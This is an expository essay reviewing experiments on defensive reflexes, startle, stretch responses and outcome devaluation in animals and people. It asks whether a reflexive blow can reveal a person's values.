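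Other experiments have traced how the brain produces different reactions to the same threat. A dark spot that expands overhead, like a diving bird, makes mice freeze or run for shelter. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, sends signals about the spot along separate routes, including one that promotes freezing and another that promotes escape. Tseng and colleagues report that mice ran when researchers inactivated a relay on the freezing route and froze when they inactivated one on the escape route. Two mice that behave differently may therefore differ only in which route prevailed. These experiments used visual threats rather than touch, so they do not show which routes signals from a grab would take.

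In a similar experiment on people, a virtual predator chased volunteers through a maze and could catch them and inflict pain. As it approached, brain activity shifted from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people weigh options, to the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. The shift was greater when the volunteers expected severe pain. The volunteers were still steering through the maze, which is a learned skill with a goal, so activity in the periaqueductal gray does not by itself show that a movement is an innate reaction or that the person has stopped deciding.

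### Defence without the higher brain

The periaqueductal gray (PAG) is a region of the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Henderson, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia*, call it the core defensive circuit and review the animal experiments behind this claim. Stimulating certain sites higher in the brain makes an animal defend itself, but not if researchers have destroyed the PAG. If they instead destroy the higher sites and stimulate the PAG, the animal still defends itself. The higher sites therefore seem to act through the PAG, which can produce defensive behavior without them.

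Experimenters have also injected tiny amounts of an excitatory chemical into the PAG of freely moving rats. Injections towards the front of its lateral part made the rats face a threat and back away, and increased blood flow to the head and face. Researchers call this response "fight", although it may not include a strike. Injections further back made the rats flee and increased blood flow to the hind legs. Pain signals from the face mostly reach the front region and those from the rest of the body mostly reach the rear, so the anatomy alone gives no reason to expect that a man will hit out rather than run when someone seizes his arm.

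Henderson and colleagues found signs of similar organisation in people. They applied brief, painful heat to 25 volunteers in a powerful MRI scanner. Heat on the face activated the front of the lateral PAG, and heat on the arm or leg activated the rear. This shows that the human PAG receives signals in much the same arrangement, but it does not show that activity there would make a person fight or flee.

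Animals can produce a defensive display without a cerebral cortex. In 1928 the American physiologist Philip Bard reported removing much of the forebrain from cats. When the anaesthetic wore off, the cats arched their backs, lashed their tails, struck out with their claws and tried to bite, with little or no provocation. In other cats Bard cut further back, and he found that the full display disappeared once he had removed the rear of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain. He concluded that the display required this region. Later research placed the core of the defensive system lower in the brain. According to Henderson and colleagues, damage to the hypothalamus does not prevent spontaneous defensive behaviour, and animals can produce coordinated fight and flight with no input from above the brainstem.

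If a cat can attack without a cortex, an attack does not require a plan, a belief about who is there or a view of what makes a good life. Perhaps a man's defensive blow does not either. However, an intact brain may work differently from the parts that remain when the cortex is removed. Bard's cats lashed out at almost anything, whereas healthy cats tolerate a lot of handling, which suggests that the higher brain normally restrains such attacks. A man's blow could therefore be evidence of weak restraint even if his cortex played no part in producing it. Weak restraint may come from tiredness, drink or long practice at fighting, so it is hardly evidence that he wants to hurt people.

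### Defence without felt fear

In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) argues that the brain circuits that detect threats and produce defensive responses are not the ones that produce the conscious feeling of fear. He regrets having called the threat circuits the fear system, because the name encouraged people to think that feeling afraid makes animals freeze. The same distinction applies if the man says he hit out because he was frightened.

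Much of his evidence comes from people. In a typical experiment, experimenters repeatedly follow a harmless signal with a mild shock until the signal alone produces a bodily response. People with damage to the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, still acquire the response but cannot consciously remember the training, while people with damage to the amygdala remember the training but do not acquire the response. Threatening images shown too briefly for people to notice can also produce bodily responses, and these people report no particular feeling even when asked to look for one. Conversely, a woman whose amygdala was damaged on both sides could still feel afraid.

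These findings make fear a doubtful explanation of the blow. The man may have felt afraid only as he hit, or just afterwards, and then assumed that fear had caused the blow. If he says he felt nothing, he may be right, and an observer should not take this as a sign that he acted in cold blood. The experiments mostly measured bodily responses much simpler than a punch, so applying them to the man in the corridor is an extrapolation. It is a reasonable one because the PAG helps to organise many defensive responses.

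LeDoux does not claim that fear never guides behaviour. If the man felt afraid when he saw the dark corridor and chose another route, his fear could have contributed to that decision. This fits Byrnes's view that such a detour is better evidence of the man's values than the blow.

### Flexible responses at high speed

The taxonomy can be read as a ranking from rigid reflexes to flexible decisions. Barrett and Finlay (2018) argue in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* that this kind of scheme, though influential, underestimates how flexible the lower-ranked behaviors are. They attribute the underestimate to laboratory conditions. A rat alone in a featureless box has nowhere to hide, no companions to warn it, and nothing useful it can do about a sudden noise or shock, so it will look more mechanical than a rat in a field does.

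Barrett and Finlay's best example is a newly hatched zebrafish about five millimetres long. When something looms towards it, the fish can bend into a C shape and flip away in less than 24 milliseconds. If it has another 50 milliseconds, the large brainstem neuron responsible for this manoeuvre becomes less and less involved, and the direction of escape becomes less predictable. With up to 200 milliseconds, the fish can use much of its brain and take hiding places into account. They conclude that "duration should not be confused with control".

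The unpredictability helps the fish because predators learn to exploit prey that always flee the same way. It is also a reason to be careful about inferring values from a defensive strike. If evolution has favoured some randomness in defence, one man may strike where another ducks, or the same man may do each on different days, without any difference in values.

Barrett and Finlay also reject the idea that each defensive behaviour has its own ready-made circuit. A running animal has to adjust to slopes, obstacles and tired muscles, so its brain assembles the movement from many parts at several levels, and can achieve the same goal with different combinations of muscles. They think defensive movements probably work the same way. The argument is partly an analogy with other movements, and the PAG experiments count somewhat against it, since destroying one small region can abolish the effects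 of stimulation elsewhere. But a widely distributed system could still depend on a single bottleneck, so the experiments do not refute the argument.

The objection shows that a fast blow can still be shaped by the man or his surroundings. It gives less support to the claim that the blow reflects his values. Barrett and Finlay call even the fastest defences purposeful, but the young zebrafish's escape is purposeful only in that it serves survival and fits the circumstances. They also accept that an animal that must act immediately may move without correcting its errors. A man who hits his friend in the dark seems to be in that position.

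In a recent model, defensive behaviour in mice results from inference. Khurana, Mussetto and colleagues (2026), in *Fleeing is believing*, studied mice that could approach a caged aggressive male or stay in a shelter. On each of three days, the researchers let the aggressor out to attack some of the mice, stopping each attack after six to ten bites. Afterwards, these mice spent less time near the cage and more in the shelter than mice the aggressor had never been able to reach.

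The researchers then built a simulated mouse that does not know at first whether the other animal is dangerous. It approaches to find out, and flees once it is confident enough that it faces a threat. The simulated mouse hesitated and dashed for shelter, though nobody had programmed it to do either. Its overall behaviour was close to that of the real mice, but a much simpler model of random movement matched them about as well in some cases and better in one. The good fit is therefore only modest evidence that mice reason this way.

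The model is useful here mainly because it separates two explanations of the same flight. A mouse may flee sooner because it needs less evidence to treat another animal as a threat, or because it has a stronger preference for the shelter. Being attacked could change either. Likewise, a man who hits out sooner than other people may be quicker to assume that a hand is an attacker's, or may care less about hurting the person it belongs to. Only the second explanation concerns his values rather than his expectations. Khurana and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately in mice because they had minutes of movement from each mouse and had assumed in advance what mice prefer, whereas a single blow provides far less data.

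### What "reflex" and "voluntary" mean

The disagreement about flexibility is partly about words. At a workshop in Florida in 1998, five researchers who study the control of movement tried to settle what "reflex" and "voluntary" mean. They failed, and later jointly set out their differing views.

Three of them connect voluntary behaviour with consciousness and the ability to suppress a movement. One defines a reflex as a triggered response that a person cannot voluntarily alter while it is under way. By this definition the flinch is a reflex, but a long enough swing is not, because it lasts longer than a person needs to react. He would call such a swing preprogrammed, like walking, which can run by itself but can also be changed or stopped. Another says that a movement is voluntary to the extent that the person can influence it, even without paying attention to it.

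This matches how most people use the words, and it explains some strange medical cases. After certain strokes, a patient's hand may reach out and grasp things while the patient watches in annoyance and perhaps sits on it to keep it still. The movement is complex and appears to have a goal, but the patient does not control it. People with Tourette's syndrome do not want to tic, but they can hold back their tics for a while, until the urge becomes too strong. So even if the man in the corridor could have held back his blow, it would not follow that he wanted to strike.

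Whether a person could have suppressed a movement is hard to verify, though. People often cannot say whether they could have stopped an absent-minded movement they made a moment ago. Even a deliberate punch has parts that nobody chooses. Muscles in the back tighten before the arm moves, and a person cannot prevent this without abandoning the punch.

The other two researchers do not use consciousness to separate reflexes from voluntary behaviour, and see only differences in complexity between them. One would keep the word "reflex" for the simplest responses, which pass through very few connections between neurons. The other says that an observer can predict a reflex from what has just happened, while voluntary behaviour also depends on events long past. For example, a tap on the knee is usually enough to predict a kick, but predicting a greeting between old acquaintances also requires knowing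 their history and characters. On this view, no behaviour is purely reflexive or purely voluntary, and neuroscientists will count more behaviour as reflex as they learn to predict more of it.

The patient's wandering hand is a problem for this approach, because its movements are complex and difficult to predict but hardly voluntary. The approach still works well as a guide to evidence, because it agrees with the likelihood ratio. If an observer could predict a blow from the grab alone, the blow reveals nothing particular about the man. A blow that also depends on his history carries some information about that history, though not necessarily about his values.

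## Experiments in which reflexes change with stakes, goals and attitudes

Researchers can test whether a trigger alone predicts a reflex by setting off a small reflex many times in the same person and changing one thing at a time. They have found that circumstances can double the size of a reflex or cut it by more than two-thirds, even when the trigger stays the same.

These changes may have nothing to do with values. A reflex may get stronger because the danger seems greater, because of what the person is trying to do at that moment, or because he has a lasting concern for somebody. Only the last would help an observer learn what the man in the corridor cares about, and it is the hardest to isolate.

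### The hand-blink reflex

A strong electric shock to a nerve in the wrist makes most people blink, although blinking does not protect the wrist. Researchers call this the hand-blink reflex and measure it with electrodes on the muscle around the eye. According to *The blink reflex magnitude is continuously adjusted*, the muscle responds after about 45 milliseconds, and the circuit that produces the blink lies entirely in the brainstem.

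Versace, Campostrini and colleagues (2021), in *Prepulse inhibition vs cognitive modulation of the hand-blink reflex*, found that 14 of 20 volunteers reliably blinked in response to a shock. They gave these 14 people the same shock with the hand resting beside the body and with the hand about 10 centimetres in front of the face. With the hand near the face, the blink was about half as large again and came about 3 milliseconds sooner. Other laboratories have also found a larger blink when the hand is near the face. The usual explanation is that a sudden event close to the eyes is more likely to injure them, so the cerebral cortex makes the brainstem circuit more excitable in advance.

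Danger explains this better than values do, because the volunteers presumably cared about their eyes just as much when their hands were by their sides. In earlier experiments, the increase also grew with the probability of a shock near the face, and a thin screen between the hand and the eye eliminated it.

Versace and colleagues then warned the volunteers a tenth of a second before the strong shock, with a barely noticeable shock to a finger of the other hand. The warning cut the blink to less than 40 per cent of its usual size, and to less than 30 per cent if that finger was also near the face. When the volunteers triggered the strong shock themselves, the blink fell to about 40 per cent. Likewise, the man in the corridor might flinch less if he heard the scrape of a shoe just before the grab, though his character would be the same.

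Training can also change the reflex. Biggio, Bisio and colleagues (2019), in *Defensive peripersonal space is modified by a learnt protective posture*, compared 13 boxers with 13 people who had never boxed. Boxers learn to hold their hands in front of their faces to block punches. When they held a hand still near the face, their blinks did not show the usual increase, and this effect was stronger in those who had boxed for longer. It disappeared when they moved the hand towards or away from the face. The boxers' blinks probably differed because years of practice had taught them to treat a raised hand as protection, not because they cared less about their eyes.

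An observer who saw only a large blink would have to consider many other possible causes. *Muscular effort increases hand-blink reflex magnitude* adds effort to a list that already included anxiety, chronic pain, blindness, the motion of the hand and the presence of other people.

### Another person's hand and another person's face

The effect of other people on reflexes is the most relevant to values. Fossataro, Sambo and colleagues studied this effect in three experiments, each with different volunteers (*Interpersonal interactions and empathy modulate perception of threat and defensive responses*, 2016). The other person was usually another volunteer and sometimes a member of the laboratory, but the researchers always introduced them as a fellow participant.

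In one experiment, 20 people received shocks to the wrist that made them blink. Their blinks were 93 per cent larger on average when they held that hand about 4 centimetres from their face than when they held it far away. In another condition, the participant's hand stayed near the knee under a towel while another person's hand moved close to the participant's face. The participants knew that this person's wrist was receiving shocks too. Their blinks grew by 41 per cent, although their own wrist was no nearer to their eyes than before.

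A second group of 20 people held a hand near someone else's face. Their blinks grew by 35 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when the hand was near their own face. But the participant and the other person faced the same way, so a hand close to the other person's face might also have been fairly close to the participant's.

Fossataro and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 15 new volunteers and added a condition in which the two people faced each other. This let the participant reach towards the other person's face while keeping the hand far from their own. The blink still grew by 34 per cent, about as much as when the pair faced the same way (31 per cent). Holding the hand near the participant's own face increased it by 55 per cent.

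A blink cannot protect someone else's eyes, so the participants were not blinking to help. Fossataro and colleagues suggest that people represent a threat to another person partly as a threat to themselves. If so, the larger blink could be evidence of concern without expressing it, as a blush can be evidence of affection that did not guide it. But people might also react to any hand close to any face because they have learned that it can do damage. This would be a judgement of danger, which requires no concern for the person in danger.

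To find out whether concern was involved, the researchers gave the 15 volunteers an empathy questionnaire. One of its four scales measures empathic concern, with statements about, for example, feeling protective towards someone who is being exploited. Volunteers who scored higher on this scale showed a larger increase in the blink when the pair sat face to face. The correlation was 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

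This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a reflex varies with how much people care about others, but it is fragile. With only 15 people, a correlation of about 0.6 is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.15 to 0.85. The p-value was 0.012, just under the 0.0125 threshold the researchers had set to correct for testing four scales. They also tested the same four scales with the pair facing the same way, and correcting for all eight tests would have lowered the threshold to about 0.006, which the result would not have met.

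The results from the other arrangement are a further reason for doubt. When the pair faced the same way, the correlation with empathic concern was −0.3, which was not statistically significant. The blink increased by nearly the same amount on average in both arrangements, and it is not obvious why concern for the other person should matter only when the two are face to face. Fossataro and colleagues also argue that general unease about touching someone does not explain the result, because the correlation with a scale of personal distress was weaker, at 0.4. However, a sample of 15 is too small to distinguish that from the 0.6 for empathic concern.

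### How pictures change the startle

In most startle experiments, people hear a sudden burst of noise while they look at a picture. *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, a chapter of a university textbook, says that people blink harder at the noise when they are looking at something unpleasant, such as a snake or a mutilated body. Pleasant pictures usually make the blink smaller. *Toward an Understanding of the Emotion-modulated Startle Eyeblink Reflex* gives a common explanation: an unpleasant picture matches the unpleasant noise and a pleasant picture does not, and a person already in a defensive state is more ready to make a defensive movement.

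Here too, the changes often depend on how dangerous something looks. *In the face of anger* reviews experiments in which adults startled more while looking at angry faces than at happy or neutral ones. In one, only angry men's faces had this effect, perhaps because people associate men more with aggression. A viewer who startles more while looking at an angry man probably expects more harm from him, and doesn't necessarily care less about men.

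Attention also affects the size of the blink. An interesting picture can make the blink smaller even if the picture is unpleasant, while deliberately attending to something can make it larger. In *Startle Reflex Modification*, researchers set off blinks with noises or puffs of air and directed people's attention to one or the other. When they described the puff neutrally, blinks were larger to whichever kind of stimulus people were attending to. Describing the same puff as unpleasant made blinks larger in general, with the greatest increase when people attended to the puff.

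People's goals can override the effect of emotion on a reflex. Panayiotou, van Oyen Witvliet and colleagues report two experiments that showed this in *A startling absence of emotion effects* (2011). Participants imagined emotional scenes and responded as quickly as possible when they heard a startling noise. Their heart rates and ratings showed that the scenes aroused emotion, but whether a scene was pleasant or unpleasant no longer appeared to affect their startle blinks. An observer who relied on the blinks would have wrongly concluded that these people felt the same about every scene.

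Even when emotion reliably changes a reflex, the change may not match the values a person would defend when calm. A conservationist who has spent her career protecting snakes may still blink harder at a photograph of one.

### Startle and racial attitudes

Social psychologists have used the startle reflex to look for attitudes that people may not admit. If unpleasant pictures make the startle blink stronger, a White person who dislikes Black people might blink harder while looking at a Black face than at a White one.

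Amodio, Harmon-Jones and Devine tested this in 2003 with White Americans who had completed a questionnaire about why they try to avoid prejudice. People with high internal motivation say prejudice conflicts with their own values, while people with high external motivation say they want to avoid other people's disapproval. Someone can score high on both. The participants looked at photographs of White, Black and Asian faces, and the noise came either 400 or 4,000 milliseconds after each face appeared.

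*Probing Prejudice with Startle Eyeblink Modification* (Vanman, Ryan and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants' startle blinks varied with their prejudice. At 4,000 milliseconds after a face appeared, when the startle usually reflects emotion, the more prejudiced participants blinked harder at Black faces than at White ones. At 400 milliseconds, the most prejudiced blinked less strongly at Black faces, which is more likely to be an effect of attention. Asian faces had no such effect, so participants were not reacting this way to every racial group other than their own.

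The people with high internal motivation are the most informative for this question, because they had stated a value that their startle response could match or conflict with. Within this group, people with low external motivation showed less racial bias in their blinks than people with high external motivation. When a separate group rated their feelings about the faces, those with high internal motivation reported less bias than those with low internal motivation, whether their external motivation was high or low.

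The startle therefore did not simply follow the values that people endorsed. Two people might both sincerely reject prejudice, and one of them might still blink harder at a Black face. One explanation is that her values have not yet changed an automatic association she learned long ago. She would then resemble the visitors on Gendler's glass walkway, who tremble although they believe it will hold them. Another explanation is that seeing a Black face made her anxious about appearing prejudiced. Her larger blink would then come from a wish not to seem racist, and an observer who took it as a sign of hostility would be wrong.

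Amodio and Devine (2006) distinguish automatic evaluations of a group from automatic stereotypes about it. They avoid the term "implicit prejudice" because it suggests beliefs that people consciously endorse.

Other studies have not consistently found the effect. According to Vanman and colleagues, a 2000 study by Phelps and colleagues found no significant effect of race on the startle, although differences in people's startle correlated with differences in their amygdala activity. In 2006 Brown, Bradley and Lang showed Black and White participants photographs of people in pleasant and unpleasant scenes. The startle varied with the type of scene but not with the race of the people in it.

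Vanman and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 30 White students in Los Angeles, who looked at photographs of smiling Black and White students. At 800 and 4,500 milliseconds, they blinked less while looking at Black faces, the opposite of what dislike should produce. The difference was unrelated to their scores on a questionnaire about racism. Vanman and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, since interesting pictures tend to make the blink smaller. In a second experiment, 109 Black and White students responded more slowly to a tone while looking at a face of the other race, which also suggests that these faces held their attention.

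None of the 30 students scored above the midpoint of the racism questionnaire, so the experiment could not show how people with strong prejudices would startle. Students with higher racism scores did, however, frown slightly more at Black faces than at White ones (a correlation of 0.48) and smile less at them (−0.42), as measured by electrodes over the brow and cheek muscles. Other bodily responses may therefore track prejudice even though the startle did not in this experiment.

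Vanman and colleagues suggest that attitudes affect the startle only when a picture is threatening enough. They cite a study by Mahaffey and colleagues in which men who reported more bias against gay people startled more while looking at pictures of naked men. Paulus, Renn and Wentura likewise report in *One plus one is more than two* (2019) that a face's group membership and expression influence the startle in combination. The suggestion by Vanman and colleagues is reasonable, but unless researchers can say beforehand which pictures are threatening enough, it makes the theory harder to test, because they can explain a larger blink by dislike and a smaller one by interest.

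The same person's bias may also vary over time. Psychologists often attribute differences in bias to lasting differences between people, but Brancaleone (2025) points out that how well a person regulates bias also changes from moment to moment, and tests whether this depends partly on how much they attend to race. Researchers have also often treated laboratory tests of bias as measures of how strongly someone associates a race with a stereotype. Bartholow and Henry (2010) criticize this in *Response Conflict and Affective Responses*, because performance also depends on how well the person handles conflicting responses. A single result could therefore reflect how distracted the person was during the test as well as any lasting attitude.

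### Reflexes that follow instructions

Suddenly pulling a person's bent arm straight stretches the biceps, and the muscle contracts in response. In 1956, the physiologist Peter Hammond used this stretch reflex to test whether a person's intentions could change a seemingly involuntary response. He told people in advance either to resist the pull or to let go, then measured the electrical activity in the muscle.

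The muscle responds in stages. The short-latency response starts after about 20 milliseconds and comes from a circuit in the spinal cord. Hammond's instruction made little difference to it. The long-latency response starts after about 50 milliseconds and passes partly through the brain, including the motor cortex. It was strong when people meant to resist and much weaker when they meant to let go. Nobody can feel a pull and decide how to respond in 50 milliseconds, so the intention must have set up the response before the pull came.

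Pruszynski, Kurtzer and Scott (2008) used visible targets because a spoken instruction does not specify exactly what people are trying to do. A robot pushed each participant's arm, and the participant had to bring their hand to a target. The targets were placed so that the same push would carry the hand into one and away from another. The long-latency response was stronger when the push carried the hand away from the target and the muscle had to pull it back. The response between 20 and 45 milliseconds after the push did not change with the target.

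Early spinal responses are also somewhat flexible. In 2019 Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski reported that the spinal stretch response of the wrist muscles accounted for elbow movement and arm orientation in a way that helped return the hand to where it had been. This shows that the spinal cord can combine information from several joints, but not that a goal the person had just adopted changed the response.

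Crago, Houk and Hasan argued in 1976 that instructions do not adjust the stretch reflex. On their view, a person who means to resist a pull prepares a movement, and the pull releases it early. Valls-Solé and colleagues found that a startle can release a prepared movement in much the same way. Whether instructions adjust the reflex or lead the person to prepare a movement, the person's intention affected what his arm did within a tenth of a second of the pull.

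This is good evidence that a current goal can influence a very fast movement. If the friend in the corridor pulls the man's arm, the first tug of resistance may depend on whether the man had already braced himself to hold his ground, so an observer could learn something about his intention from it. But Hammond's volunteers resisted because he had told them to, and a few minutes later they let go because he told them to do that instead. Their responses changed completely while what they cared about stayed the same. The only value those responses showed was perhaps a steady wish to cooperate with the experimenter.

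### Near-body responses as values of actions

Giandomenico Iannetti, who worked on several of the hand-blink experiments, and Rory Bufacchi have proposed a theory in which the reflex itself involves values of a kind. In *An Action Field Theory of Peripersonal Space*, Bufacchi and Iannetti (2018) argue that each response to an object around the body reflects how relevant it is, at that moment, to take an action that would create or avoid contact with the object. Many researchers had described the space around the body as a zone with a boundary, inside which responses become stronger. Bufacchi and Iannetti object that responses change gradually with distance and also depend on tools, walking, other people and whether the object is pleasant or harmful. *Movement of environmental threats modifies the relevance of the defensive eye-blink* applies the theory to the hand-blink reflex and treats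 the size of the blink at each hand position as a measure of how useful blinking would be there.

Bufacchi, Somervail and colleagues, in *Egocentric value maps of the near-body environment*, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, turn the theory into a reinforcement-learning model. It makes two assumptions, that an agent receives a positive or negative reward when it touches an object and that it acts to maximise its reward. The agent learns a number Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, and updates it after each step:

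Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why the responses should be strongest near the body, even if the agent is never told that this space is special. An object moves one step closer each turn and will hit the agent unless it dodges. A hit has a value of −1, and γ is 1. On each turn the agent can stay where it is or try to dodge, and each attempt has a 0.7 chance of success. When the object is one step away, staying has a value of −1 and dodging has a value of −0.3, so dodging gains 0.7. When the object is two steps away, staying has a value of −0.3, because the agent can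 still dodge on the next turn. Dodging now has a value of −0.09, because the agent can try again if the first attempt fails, so the gain is 0.21. At three steps, the gain falls to about 0.06.

Bufacchi and colleagues compared their model with data from 21 published experiments by eight research groups. In both the model and the experiments, responses begin at a greater distance when an object is moving faster or matters more. They also extend to the tip of a tool, but only after practice with it. When the researchers trained artificial neural networks on the task, some units responded to objects near a particular body part, as did neurons that other scientists had recorded in macaque monkeys.

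This gives some support to the claim that defensive responses reflect stakes, but experiments on a few body parts and objects can often fit more than one theory. *Computational models of peripersonal space representation* reviews models by Magosso and colleagues that also reproduce stronger responses near the body, without using rewards. Magosso and colleagues built in this effect by giving stronger connections to the neurons that respond to nearby objects. Bufacchi and colleagues derive it from rewards, which is a reason to prefer their model as an explanation but does not prove that the human brainstem or cortex calculates such values.

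Even if Bufacchi and colleagues are right, an observer could not infer a person's values from the size of a response alone. In the example, the gain from dodging at one step is 0.7 if the object is certain to hit and the harm from a hit is 1, but also if the chance of a hit is one in two and the harm is 2. Someone who flinches strongly may think a hit is more likely or may mind being hit more. The same problem arises with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards.

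The word "value" also has more than one meaning. In the model, it means the predicted reward from touching something, and the researchers choose the reward. A person can have an innate response that minimises contact with insects and still decide, like Wentworth and Lorell's diner, that this response should not count against eating them.

### How to isolate concern for a particular person

An experiment on lasting concern has to keep the danger and the task the same and change only who is involved. In an adapted version of the face-to-face hand-blink experiment, a participant could hold a hand at the same distance from a close friend's face and then a stranger's, and receive the same shock each time. If blinks were larger near the friend's face, neither the participant's own danger nor the position of the hand could explain the difference.

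However, friends are also more familiar than strangers, and people may pay more attention to them or feel more relaxed with them. So the experiment would also need someone the participant knows well but dislikes. A screen in front of the other person's face would help too, because concern for that person's safety should have less effect once they are protected. The researchers could control for current goals by giving participants the same simple task throughout. They would also need independent evidence of concern, such as how much money the participant would calmly give up to spare each person a shock.

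Fossataro and colleagues did not vary the relationship, so their results could at most show a general concern for other people. The new experiment would also need more than 15 volunteers. If the true correlation between the reflex and concern were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Some of these effects are far better established than others. Many experiments have found that the blink is larger when the hand is near the face, and that instructions change the long-latency stretch response. Fossataro and colleagues found the effect of another person's face in two separate groups. The correlation with empathic concern comes from a single small sample, and the effect of racial attitudes on the startle has appeared in some studies but not others.

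An average effect can also be real and still be weak evidence about one person. Suppose that the true correlation with empathic concern is 0.6 and that both measures follow a bell curve. Someone whose blink increases by one standard deviation more than average has about a 77 per cent chance of being more concerned about others than the average person. Without the blink measurement, the chance would be 50 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.4. If the correlation is only 0.15, the chance rises to 56 per cent and the ratio is about 1.3.

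These figures hold only if the observer can measure the increase accurately, which usually takes several shocks in each position. The startle reflex is also a weak basis for judging a person's lasting attitudes, because the effect of pictures on it is not very stable over time. When researchers measured this effect twice in the same people, four weeks apart, it was only moderately stable if the pictures were new and poorly stable if they were the same.

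The man in the corridor flinched once and nobody recorded it, so no such average exists for him. None of these experiments measured a blow, which is slower than a blink and involves much more of the body. The volunteers could also see whose face was beside their hand, but the man did not know who was holding him.

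## Experiments that test whether a response tracks the value of its outcome

When a trained fighter punches whoever grabs him, an observer cannot see whether he punches because he wants what the punch achieves. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may press to get the food, or it may press whenever it sees the lever, whether or not it still wants to eat. To find out, psychologists usually make the food unwanted and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

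### The devaluation test

A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever delivers food pellets. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the lever and makes the pellets less valuable to it, either by letting it eat as many as it can or by letting it eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The test must leave out the food because, if the lever still delivered pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and stop for that reason. Without pellets, the rat can press less only by combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. A rat that does this is acting in a goal-directed way.

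Illness might also make a rat press less by reducing its interest in food or activity in general. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by using two foods. Their rats earned one by pressing and received the other regardless of what they did. Some rats then learned an aversion to the earned food and others to the free one. The first group pressed less than the second, although both had been ill.

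In 1982, Adams compared rats that had pressed a lever for food 100 times with rats that had done so 500 times. After he devalued the food, the rats with less training pressed less, but those with more training pressed as often as rats that still liked the food. A press by one of the rats with more training was therefore not evidence that it wanted the food, since it would have pressed as much without wanting it.

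A companion test leaves the food just as attractive but breaks the link between pressing the lever and getting food. The experimenter might deliver pellets equally often whether or not the rat presses, or withhold a pellet each time it does. A rat that presses to get food should stop, while one that presses out of habit should take longer to change. The equivalent test for a fighter would use a hold that punching can't break.

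Long training does not always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla reported in the 1980s that rats still responded to devaluation after extended training, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) notes that many other studies found the same. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less right after drinking some.

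The type of training seems to matter as well as the amount. Rats that choose between two responses during training tend to remain goal-directed. One explanation is that an animal trained on a single response eventually makes it so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it doesn't respond, so it loses track of what the response achieves. By this reasoning, a fighter who drills one punch against one hold is more likely to form a habit than one who spars freely, even if both throw the same number of punches.

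### Aversions that an animal has not yet discovered

Even goal-directed behaviour can be guided by an outdated value of its outcome. The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* retell a story about Dickinson. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and was mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall, not knowing that he now had an aversion to watermelon. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he took a bite he discovered that he could not stand watermelon.

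In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution in a single session, then made them ill with an injection. Before the test, some of the rats tasted the solution again with no lever present. Only these rats pressed less in the test. The others kept pressing for a drink they would have disliked as soon as they tasted it. Balleine and Dickinson call it incentive learning when an animal learns how good or bad an outcome now is by experiencing it.

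Rescorla then reported experiments in which rats pressed a lever less for a food that had been paired with illness, even though they had not tasted it since. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) suggested that Rescorla's results differed from earlier ones because the response was closer to the food. In the earlier experiments, rats pressed the lever and then pushed a panel to reach the food, and they pushed the panel less as soon as they had the aversion. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever was the last step before eating.

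Researchers trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar solution. Half the rats pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. To put them off the taste, half the rats received an injection immediately after drinking the solution. The other half received it six hours later, when it was too late to have that effect. In a test the next day without any sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the solution again reduced the first action and had no further effect on the final one.

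Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. Learned signals of the food's arrival directly affect the action closer to the food, so a new aversion changes that action immediately. For the earlier action, the animal relies on its memory of how good the food was when it last tasted it. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) supports the idea that rats rely on memory. Damage aimed at the part of the cortex that handles taste weakened the effect of devaluation, but only when the rats had no food during the test to remind them.

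Someone watching a thirsty rat press the lever would be right to conclude that it was trying to get the sugar, but wrong to conclude that it would enjoy it. People can often adjust sooner because someone can tell them that an outcome has changed, but being told may not always be enough. A man who has only ever hit padded opponents may know that punches injure people and still not feel how bad that is until he sees a friend doubled up. If so, his earlier punches show how hitting seemed to him when he had only done it in the gym.

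### Innate responses that defeat their own purpose

Learned responses can eventually change if they stop working, but some innate ones barely change at all. In 1986, the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment in which a food cup moved in the same direction as a hungry chick, at twice the chick's speed. If the chick ran towards the cup, the cup got further away, and if the chick ran away, the cup caught up with it. The chicks could reach the food by walking away from it, but they kept chasing the cup.

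Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described similar failures in 1961. They taught pigs to pick up large wooden coins and carry them to a money box for food. The pigs learned quickly and worked well for weeks, but then began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. A raccoon that was supposed to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, as raccoons do with food. These food-handling habits delayed the animals' reward. The Brelands at first thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them hungrier made the rooting worse.

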